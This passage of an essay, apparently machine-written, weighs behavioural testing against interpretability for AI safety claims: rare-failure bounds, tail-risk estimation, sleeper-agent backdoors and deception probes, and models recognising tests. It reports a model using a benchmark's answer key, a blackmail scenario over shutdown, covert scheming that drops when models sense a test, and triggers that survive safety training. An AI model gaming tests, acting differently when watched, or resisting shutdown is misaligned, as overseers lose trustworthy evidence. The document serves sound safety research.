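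The evidence is weaker than that comparison suggests. Habibi and colleagues also counted how often each model wrote the whole query correctly, and the results were 94.0% and 72.1%. The gap on this ordinary measure, about 22 points, is larger than the gap in the mechanism test. A model that had never seen a schema in training also passed the test for a schema-reading mechanism on more than half the pairs, which raises doubts about the test. The test's thresholds are adjustable, but the better model stayed 10 to 20 points ahead under the others they tried.

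A simple behavioural test might have worked at least as well. An evaluator could rename the column "website" to an unlikely word and check whether the model uses that word in its query. Habibi and colleagues removed the schema from the prompts, and the model trained with schemas got every query wrong. However, adding a schema also hurt the model trained without one, whose score fell from 72.1% to 10.4%, so part of each drop may come from the unfamiliar prompt format.

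### When the difference matters

The defender of testing can reply that none of this matters if the mechanisms agree on the inputs people use. A simple bound supports this. If f and g are two models and Q is the distribution of inputs in use, then

|accuracy of f on Q − accuracy of g on Q| ≤ P_Q(f(x) ≠ g(x))

Two models' accuracies cannot differ by more than the share of inputs on which the models disagree. If two copies of BERT disagree only about sentences with the subject and object swapped, and such sentences make up one input in 1,000, their accuracies differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. If they agree on every input that will ever occur, judging them by inputs and outputs alone loses nothing.

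But Q can change after the test, perhaps because the model gets new users or a new task. Attackers can also search for inputs that make the model fail. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although one rare mistake may do more damage than thousands of common ones. In the extreme case, a model with a planted trigger behaves differently from a harmless one only when the input contains the trigger, which the tester does not know about.

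In such cases it would help to use a model's internals to predict its behaviour on unseen inputs. Under the four-premise argument, this gain has to be weighed against writing more tests.

### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so either rule fit the training data. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind.

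The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "())(", which satisfy the counting rule only. Most models fell into two groups, one that accepted such strings and one that rejected them. A few judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. These models could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it misjudges half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect the rule was left over from an early stage of training, suppressed on familiar inputs but still active on unfamiliar ones. If so, no test with familiar strings would have revealed it.

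To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers examined its attention on familiar strings only. Some models had an attention head that separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Predictions were also more accurate with the attention patterns than with only settings such as the number of layers.

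Ablation unexpectedly showed that some of these attention heads worked against the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn statements into questions, and a similar attention pattern predicted how they would handle new sentences. Disabling the heads did not change how the models handled those sentences. An internal pattern can therefore be a reliable sign of a rule without being part of the mechanism that applies it.

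Anyone with query access could have identified a model's rule by testing a handful of strings. Li and colleagues also knew both rules before they looked for signs of them. Their method would be most useful when nobody can obtain the inputs that would reveal a model's rule, but that is also when it would be hardest to know what to look for.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether a language model's answers were correct after a change that should not affect them, such as writing prices with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign. They mainly used Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

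Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, can be illustrated with a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the first of the two names. Earlier research had found that models solve this task partly by computing which position the answer is in. The method has four steps:

1. Find the part of the activations that carries the position, using familiar sentences that the model completes correctly.
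2. Run the model on a new sentence and save that part.
3. Insert it while the model processes each of k familiar sentences with other names.
4. Count how often the model then chooses the name in the matching position.

If it nearly always does, the usual mechanism is probably at work in the new sentence, and the answer is probably right.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence, the probability it gave its answer, and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives four of their ten comparisons, with the best version of the confidence score in each.

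| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Completing a sentence with a name; names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions; distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction; reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten cases. Its advantage was large on the name task, where researchers know the mechanism well, and small on the exam questions, which share little besides their format. On unchanged exam questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation, at 0.81 against 0.79.

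This is some of the best evidence against premise 4, the claim that internal methods do no better than tests, because the method worked better than reading the model's confidence under most of the changes. But it needs a known mechanism for the task, and it has to run the model on each new input before making a prediction. That makes it better suited to checking answers during use than to predicting, before release, where the model will fail. Huang and colleagues also did not compare it with putting the same effort into more test questions.

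The task in the planned mathematics competition would be harder. Entrants will receive a model's correct solution to an olympiad problem and judge whether the model would also solve most variants of it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the organisers' trials with one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58.4% of the time, and a classifier based on signs of uncertainty during the reasoning was right 69.2% of the time. The margins of error are wide, at about 7.5 and 10 points, so the probe may be little better than guessing.

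### Several explanations of one network

Critics of interpretability can object that several explanations may fit a model's activations, just as several mechanisms may explain its outputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed Boolean functions, which take and return values of true or false.

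Researchers commonly explain a network's behaviour in one of two ways. They can find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, or they can start from an algorithm and search for the part of the network that implements it. Neither method gave a unique explanation. With the first, different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had more than one interpretation. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network under intervention, and a single algorithm matched different parts of it.

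"Exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, shows how this can happen. One can compute it as

(a or b) and not (a and b)

or as

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

The two formulas agree on all four inputs, so testing behaviour cannot distinguish them, but their intermediate steps differ. Suppose a researcher thinks a particular activation represents "a and b". If the model uses the first formula and both inputs are true, forcing this activation to "false" should change the output from false to true. If the output stays the same, the researcher has either the wrong formula or the wrong activation. Interventions can rule out explanations that testing inputs cannot, though Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation could still remain.

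The objection is less damaging to the study of internals than Moore's theorem is to outside testing. Moore's experimenter does not know what the machine will do next, whereas someone with a network's weights can calculate its output for any input and is unsure only which short description to trust. Two descriptions may both be correct at different levels of detail, as McCracken and colleagues believe of Clock and Pizza. If the descriptions make conflicting predictions, researchers can test them.

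*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a model has to choose a grammatical gender. One interpretation is that the model uses a person's profession as a stand-in for gender, and another is that it represents gender directly. Both findings are reproducible, and the only way to decide between them is to test their different predictions about unfamiliar sentences, such as ones in which the profession suggests one gender and a pronoun states the other. An engineer who wants to correct the model's bias needs to know which is right, because removing the link with professions might fix the first kind of model and leave the second unchanged.

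## Claims that a model will never do something

Many safety claims rule out behavior that nobody has seen, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or hiding security holes in the code it writes. A single bad output refutes such a claim, but good outputs prove it only if they cover every possible input, as they would if program B were tested on all 10,000 sums. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1970 that testing ordinary software can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none.

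A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, and software usually picks each token at random according to those probabilities. Unless the software excludes the least likely tokens, almost any text is possible in principle, so a claim that the model will never produce a certain kind of text is strictly false. In practice, people want to know how rare a failure is and whether that rate is acceptable.

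### What a run of clean tests allows

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, and a tester runs n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The tester can rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%, so the largest p left satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

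p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 such trials, the bound is 0.03%. If people then use the model 100 million times, the test results are compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
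|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 1 |

To bring the bound on expected failures down to one, a tester needs three times as many trials as the model will have uses. Few developers could run that many for a widely used model.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Suppose the tester gets 10,000 trials by running 100 prompts 100 times each. If failure depends mostly on the prompt, the tester has effectively tried only 100 cases, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.03%. The bound does not apply to attacks, because an attacker searches for a prompt that works instead of drawing prompts from the tester's source.

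Running each prompt once can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. When the software always picked the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

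Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter at this scale. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one answer flagged as harmful, even if the model being tested never gave a harmful answer. The differences between models suggest that the judge's errors do not explain everything, but a claim about very rare failures requires a judge that is wrong even more rarely.

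### A planted trigger and the probes that found it

The rule of three can mislead badly when tests do not resemble use, for example when they omit a model's hidden trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Planted triggers like these survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and teach the model to behave well on them. Some models learned to recognise their real trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the trainers' prompts and badly when the trigger appeared.

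Ten thousand tests without a failure, all on prompts dated 2023, would put an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate for such prompts, but no bound on the rate for prompts dated 2024. Barez and colleagues cite the experiment, in which researchers deliberately planted triggers, as evidence that safety measures based on behaviour do not reliably deal with deceptive models. The experiment shows that safety training can leave a trigger in place, but does not show that ordinary training ever creates one.

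Later in 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple linear probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave, without the researchers needing to know the trigger. To build a probe, they recorded the model's activations on short dialogues in which it answered "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. They then measured how far the activations on new prompts lay along that direction. The probes' ranking scores exceeded 0.99 on the measure that Huang and colleagues used.

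The probe is much better than a test that never includes the trigger, but it responds only when the trigger arrives. If every prompt is dated 2023, its readings will be normal, and the tester still won't know whether the model has a trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues also cautioned that planting the behaviour, as they did, may have made it unusually easy to read from activations. A model that came to deceive through ordinary training might represent its deception less clearly.

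Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues have since tested probes on a model with no planted trigger, using prompts that led it to deceive. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that the probes' ranking scores were 0.96 to 0.999, and that they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. This partly answers the objection, although prompting a model to deceive is also artificial.

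The false alarms are a bigger problem when deception is rare. Suppose 100 responses in a million are deceptive. The probes would catch at least 95 of them, but they would also flag about 10,000 honest responses, or roughly 100 for every deceptive one. The false alarm rate may be higher on difficult material. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tried two of the probes on honest text written to share surface features with deceptive text, and the probes produced false alarms. They think such probes may respond to things that often accompany deception, such as high stakes or a villainous character. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already acknowledged that their probes may detect the topic of deception instead of the act.

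### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each trial passed or failed. But a prompt that draws a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries is a nearer miss than one that does so once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. Their method has four steps:

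1. Estimate, for each test query, the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This can come from the probabilities the model gives to a particular harmful text, or from many sampled answers.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

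The straight line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 10 queries has p = e^−16, about one in 9 million, and the worst of 100 has p = e^−8, about one in 3,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the worst of 1,000 should have p = e^−4, or 1.8%, and the worst of 10,000 should have p = e^−2, or 14%. A tester who asked the first 100 queries once each would almost certainly have seen no failure.

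Jones and colleagues mostly tested Anthropic models from 2024 on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, versus 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake because it gives the developer false confidence.

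Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one fixed piece of text, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. The method doesn't require activations, so an outsider who can make enough queries could use it.

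The largest deployments in these experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the test, and real ones can be far larger. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries. A trigger that appears in none of the test queries will not affect their scores, so the line will not predict its effect.

### Using internals to sample more efficiently

Estimating a small p by plain sampling is slow, because nearly every answer is harmless. Angell and colleagues speed it up by sampling from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the alteration. They make the altered model by steering, with a vector that pushes the model away from refusing. The estimate is

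p̂ = (1/k) Σ_i [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] h(x_i)

where x_1 to x_k are answers from the altered model, q and p are the probabilities that the altered and original models give to each answer, and h is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives it once in 10. About 50 of 500 samples will contain it, each will count for 1/1,000, and the estimate will come out near one in 10,000. Plain sampling would probably have found nothing in 500 tries.

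The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues checked them against 10,000 plain samples per request, so there is little evidence that they are accurate for probabilities far below one in 10,000. If the altered model hardly ever gives some harmful answer that the original can give, the estimate will usually be too low. The researchers also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one request is weak evidence about similar ones.

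*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unaltered and uses its activations to decide which half-written answers to sample more heavily. Suppose the software starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After some tokens it pauses and groups them by their activations, and four fall into a group that looks more likely to turn harmful. The software fills 50 of the 100 places with copies of those four, and the rest with answers drawn from the other 96. It splits the four answers' total weight of 0.04 equally among the 50 copies, so each weighs 0.0008. If five of those copies end up harmful and no other answers do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%.

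Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average however the software groups the answers, so a misleading internal signal wastes samples but does not bias the result. Using internals this way is safer than relying on a probe's output, because the complete answers still determine the estimate. The researchers report better efficiency and reliability than plain sampling on both small and large models.

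### Rare inputs

Both methods start from a fixed prompt, so they cannot find a failure that depends on a prompt nobody has tried. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare inputs in a much simpler setting. They generated random inputs, such as strings of Spanish words, and tested methods for estimating how often a chosen token would be a model's top prediction. They picked tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and found the true rates by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

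Researchers compared two ways to estimate how likely a model is to produce a chosen output. One uses importance sampling on the inputs, with gradients guiding the search for input tokens that make the output more likely. The other, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that produces the output. In its better version, the researchers save the final activations from n ordinary inputs and split each into two parts, a_i + b_i. They combine every a with every b to get n² artificial activations, then count how many would produce the chosen token. With 65,536 saved activations, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but the split only ensures that they are uncorrelated.

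Importance sampling, which searches for inputs, worked better than modelling the distribution of activations, and both beat plain sampling. The importance sampling methods needed gradients, and therefore white-box access, so the result does not favour black-box testing.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching can be hopeless. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen string, but treating the output as random puts the string's probability at about 1 in 2^256. A well-hidden trigger could be just as hard to find. They suggest building a source of inputs that gives every situation the model will meet in use at least a tiny probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on those inputs.

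*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies a new activation-based method to the same test. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If an activation has a one in ten chance of passing each of six thresholds, given that it passed the one before, it has a one in a million chance of passing them all. The method estimates the chance of passing each threshold separately, generating new activations near those that passed the previous one.

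Under a scoring rule that treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat every earlier one on two of the three models and tied with the older extrapolation method on the third. When the rule penalized underestimates heavily, the extrapolation method beat the new one because it tends to overestimate. The input searches often found no example and returned zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the known true rates before scoring them, which an auditor could not do in practice. Part of the earlier result may therefore depend on the scoring.

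Activations now look more useful for this problem than they did in 2024, but the models in both studies have only one, two or four layers, and the "failure" is a single token. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates a network's expected output from its weights, without sampling. The method works on wide, untrained networks with random weights.

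### Proofs about a model

A mathematical proof could support the word "never", because it can cover every input in a defined set. The simplest proof is to run the model on all of them. For a model that finds the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64^4, or about 17 million, runs. Each extra number in the input multiplies the number of runs by 64.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues used knowledge of a network's mechanism to shorten proofs about its performance. If a model finds the largest number in a list by paying most attention to it and copying it, a proof can bound how far attention strays and how badly copying fails, without checking each list separately. They tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers trained for this task. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism,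 and among proofs of a given length, a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter guarantee. Interpretability researchers can therefore also use the length and tightness of proofs to measure how much they have understood.

Anything the explanation leaves out has to go into the proof as a worst-case error, and these errors add up from one part of the network to the next. Gross and colleagues also proved lower bounds on average accuracy, and a guarantee of 95% leaves room for a trigger that affects one input in a million. To exclude the trigger, the proof would have to give a guarantee tight to within one in a million or deal with the worst input directly. A proof about a chatbot would also need a formal definition of harm, which nobody has.

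### What laws ask developers to show

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments are already asking for evidence of three kinds of claim that behavioural tests cannot establish: that a model has no hidden objectives, that it shows no early signs of escaping human control, and that its ability to cause a catastrophe is limited. They say the tests underdetermine these claims, because a model that conceals an objective throughout testing produces the same results as a model that has none. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to support claims about bias or robustness within stated limits, and to show that a model has some ability.

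One review covered 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, including the EU AI Act, California's SB-53, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Singapore's AI Verify did best, because its tests can check most of the claims it calls for. The EU act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interpret the output correctly, but does not specify how to establish that they can.

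Their logic is stronger than their reading of the law. By their own account, SB-53 requires a developer to publish a report on how it assessed catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. They infer the further demand to show that a model has no hidden objectives, arguing that the report would be meaningless without that assumption. They grant that a developer can comply without showing this, and that regulators may have chosen to require a careful process because proof is unattainable. They also checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts.

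They propose that developers voluntarily give outside evaluators three kinds of internal evidence for a specific claim, such as that a model refuses to help make biological weapons:

1. A probe that recognises the relevant requests, with a ranking score of at least 0.95 on new examples.
2. A patching experiment that identifies components the refusal depends on.
3. A comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit appeared during safety training.

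An evaluator would reproduce each result on secure hardware, with a fixed computing budget, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu think evaluators could do this now for probes and smaller patching experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for all three kinds of evidence on the largest models. Evaluators would also need access to activations, which even those now embedded at Anthropic may not have.

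A sceptic can reply that internal methods cannot certify absence either. Seth and Sankarapu largely agree, and say that mechanistic interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap by itself. They say the strongest objection to their plan is that it might replace weak behavioural evidence with weak internal evidence that looks more scientific. They answer that three different kinds of evidence are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. This is reasonable, but all three could miss a mechanism that nobody thought to look for.

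The rule of three also applies to probes, so a probe that catches all 300 examples of deception in a test could still miss 1% of similar cases, and more of unfamiliar ones. The plan also leaves out the hardest claims, such as "the model has no hidden objective", because it covers only claims that an evaluator can check on a set of examples, such as "the model refuses these requests". The evidence could usefully show that a refusal has an identifiable basis inside the model, but a model with that basis could also have a trigger.

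Internal evidence can still lower the risk. A probe that runs while the model is in use may react to a trigger that never appeared in tests before release. Seth and Sankarapu also cite an auditing game, in which investigators looked for a deliberately trained flaw, as a sign that access to internals helps. If their pilot fails, they would rather governments ask developers to support narrower claims than accept weaker evidence for the original ones.

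Some researchers would limit what a model can do instead of trying to prove what it will not do. If an agent cannot publish code until a person or a separate program approves it, the risk depends partly on how well the approval process works, even if the agent has a hidden trigger. Seth and Sankarapu reply that laws often concern the model itself. Their reply is weaker for a law like SB-53, which by their description requires developers to explain how they assessed the risk of catastrophe, because a developer could include such limits in its explanation.

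## When the model recognises that it is being tested

Evan Hubinger's team planted the triggers in their sleeper agents. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may have a trigger that nobody planted, because the signs of a test are part of its input and can change its behaviour. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model says it is being tested. It directly threatens premise 2 of the argument for judging models by results, the claim that tests can estimate behaviour in use. Even a long run of tests without a failure then puts an upper bound on the failure rate only in situations that look like tests.

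In March 2026 Anthropic reported that when it ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, the model found the answer key and used it. The model had recognised that the questions were far more specific than ordinary requests and worked out which benchmark they came from. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Evaluation Differential* that the model got around the test by using the same skill the test was supposed to measure. Recognising the test raised the model's score for ability here, but in a safety test the worry is that it will lead a model to behave better than it would in use.

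### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a measure of the gap. For some property of behaviour, such as how often an agent secretly breaks a rule, the Evaluation Differential is

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is the rate on a set of tasks given in contexts that resemble tests, and P_D is the rate on the same tasks given in contexts that resemble ordinary use. The contexts might differ in their instructions, their formatting or the tools they provide. The scoring rule must be the same in both, or the gap between P_T and P_D could come from the scoring. The definition treats the context as one more input and does not imply that models are aware in any philosophical sense.

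Suppose an agent breaks the rule in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If other evidence puts ED at −0.20, the rate in use is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, or 25%, and the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it. In general, a claim that P_D is at most τ is false whenever ED < P_T − τ.

An average over both kinds of context can hide the gap completely. One model might always break the rule in tests and never in use, while another breaks it half the time in both. If half the runs come from each kind of context, both models score 50%, but ED is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Most evaluations are even less informative because they contain only test-like contexts, and therefore measure only P_T.

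If a model wrote a working exploit during a test, it can write one, whether or not it recognised the test. An estimate of how often it would do so in use is less reliable, and a claim that it would rarely do so may be badly wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues think test recognition affects measurements of deception most, because a model that recognises a test has the most reason to suppress deception.

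They list four kinds of evidence that an auditor might collect:

| Evidence | What the auditor examines | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural differential | Whether behaviour changes between test-like and ordinary contexts | Queries | Does not show why it changes |
| Verbalised recognition | Whether the model writes that it is in a test | Outputs, including any visible chain of thought | Misses recognition that the model does not write down |
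| Latent recognition | Whether activations represent the situation as a test | Usually the developer's cooperation | The reading may be wrong |
| Context-cue sensitivity | Which details of the context cause the change | Many queries | Costly, and can miss details that matter only in combination |

They put behaviour first in their scheme because safety claims are about what a model does, and because outsiders can measure behaviour without the developer's help.

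### Stated and unstated awareness

The easiest evidence to collect is a model's own statement that it might be in a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 made such statements in about 9% of transcripts from one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 made them significantly more often than earlier models.

These counts are a lower limit, since a model may represent a situation as a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes evaluation awareness as significant and not always verbalised. Training can also make the undercount worse. If trainers reward a model for transcripts that don't mention tests, it may stop mentioning them but still behave differently when tested.

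Asking a model afterwards whether it was being tested doesn't reliably show whether it recognised the test at the time. The model can reread the whole transcript and notice clues that had no effect on it earlier, and a deceptive model could lie. Researchers at Anthropic therefore developed a way to get a written description from a single activation.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of one language model. One copy, the target, stays frozen. The second becomes a verbaliser, which turns an activation into words, and the third becomes a reconstructor, which turns the words back into an activation. A training step goes like this:

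1. Run the target on some text and save the activation h at one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. Give the verbaliser a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h inserted in place of one token's vector. It writes a short text, z.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which has no access to h or the original text. It produces a vector ĥ.
4. Measure the error, ‖h − ĥ‖².
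5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so a good deal of each activation did not survive the trip through words.

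The training objective does not reward truth or even readable English, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. In early experiments without that step, some runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers also paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

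To test whether the descriptions of activations are related to behaviour, the researchers used a toy task about grading. The user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions of an activation just after the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty" in them, and rebuilt an activation from each version. When they steered the model with the difference between the two activations, it gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect. The result is fragile, because small changes to the prompt alter what the model does, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

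### What the descriptions showed about Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for unstated awareness in 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of ability. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's response and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. Another model read the descriptions and marked the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 presented the situation as a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with that model on 97% of them.

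By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never stated suspicion. Stated awareness exceeded 5% on only one evaluation, in which the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

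Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives three of the rates. The descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The rate was under 1% in real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. The short account refers only to "Claude", but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues specify that all their awareness experiments used Opus 4.6, so the three rates apply to that model.

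The gap between tests and real conversations is the strongest part of this evidence. The percentages depend on an arbitrary rule. If each description had a 0.5% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and these errors were independent, about 22% of transcripts with 50 descriptions would contain at least one error. The low rate in real conversations shows that errors are not that common on ordinary text, but they could be more common on text that looks like an exam. The researchers took their 5% threshold from another comparison, in which the measure flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff, both about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%.

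The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test it found less awareness than the model openly stated, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. Even descriptions of tokens right beside a stated suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations with each other. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

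Descriptions can also be wrong. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that their claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time, and their claims about specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time. Themes that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable than single details. Researchers can check claims about topics and details against the text the model was reading, but they have no similar check for claims about what the model believes. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might infer from exam-like features in an activation that the text is a test, even if the target did not.

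Reading activations this way also takes a lot of compute. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million. That is too much for constant monitoring, which a simple probe can do with much less compute.

### Changing the awareness and repeating the test

A model could recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change that recognition and see whether the behaviour changes.

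In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI edited models' written reasoning to see how awareness of being tested affected their behaviour. They had trained OpenAI's reasoning models not to scheme, that is, not to pursue unwanted goals covertly. After the training, the models took covert actions less often, but they also wrote more often that they might be in a test. The Decoder, which names the models as o3 and o4-mini, reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed this awareness from the reasoning, and less common when they added it. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the rate without awareness as "substantially higher".

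At least part of the improvement therefore depended on recognising the test. It is harder to say how much would remain once the models are in use, because researchers edited the models' reasoning in an artificial scenario, where the rate of covert action is not P_D. The experiment also changed only the awareness that appears in the text. The companies did not state a maximum acceptable rate that anyone could check the models against.

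Steering can affect a model's awareness of being tested even when that awareness does not appear in its output. During its audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic recorded activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and on a matched prompt that did not. The auditors used the difference between the two sets of activations as a steering vector at every layer and reran the tests, steering the model away from the representation of a test. They scaled the vectors so that a strength of 1 corresponds to the average length of an activation in the middle of the network, and went no further than −0.1 because the model generally stayed coherent up to that strength.

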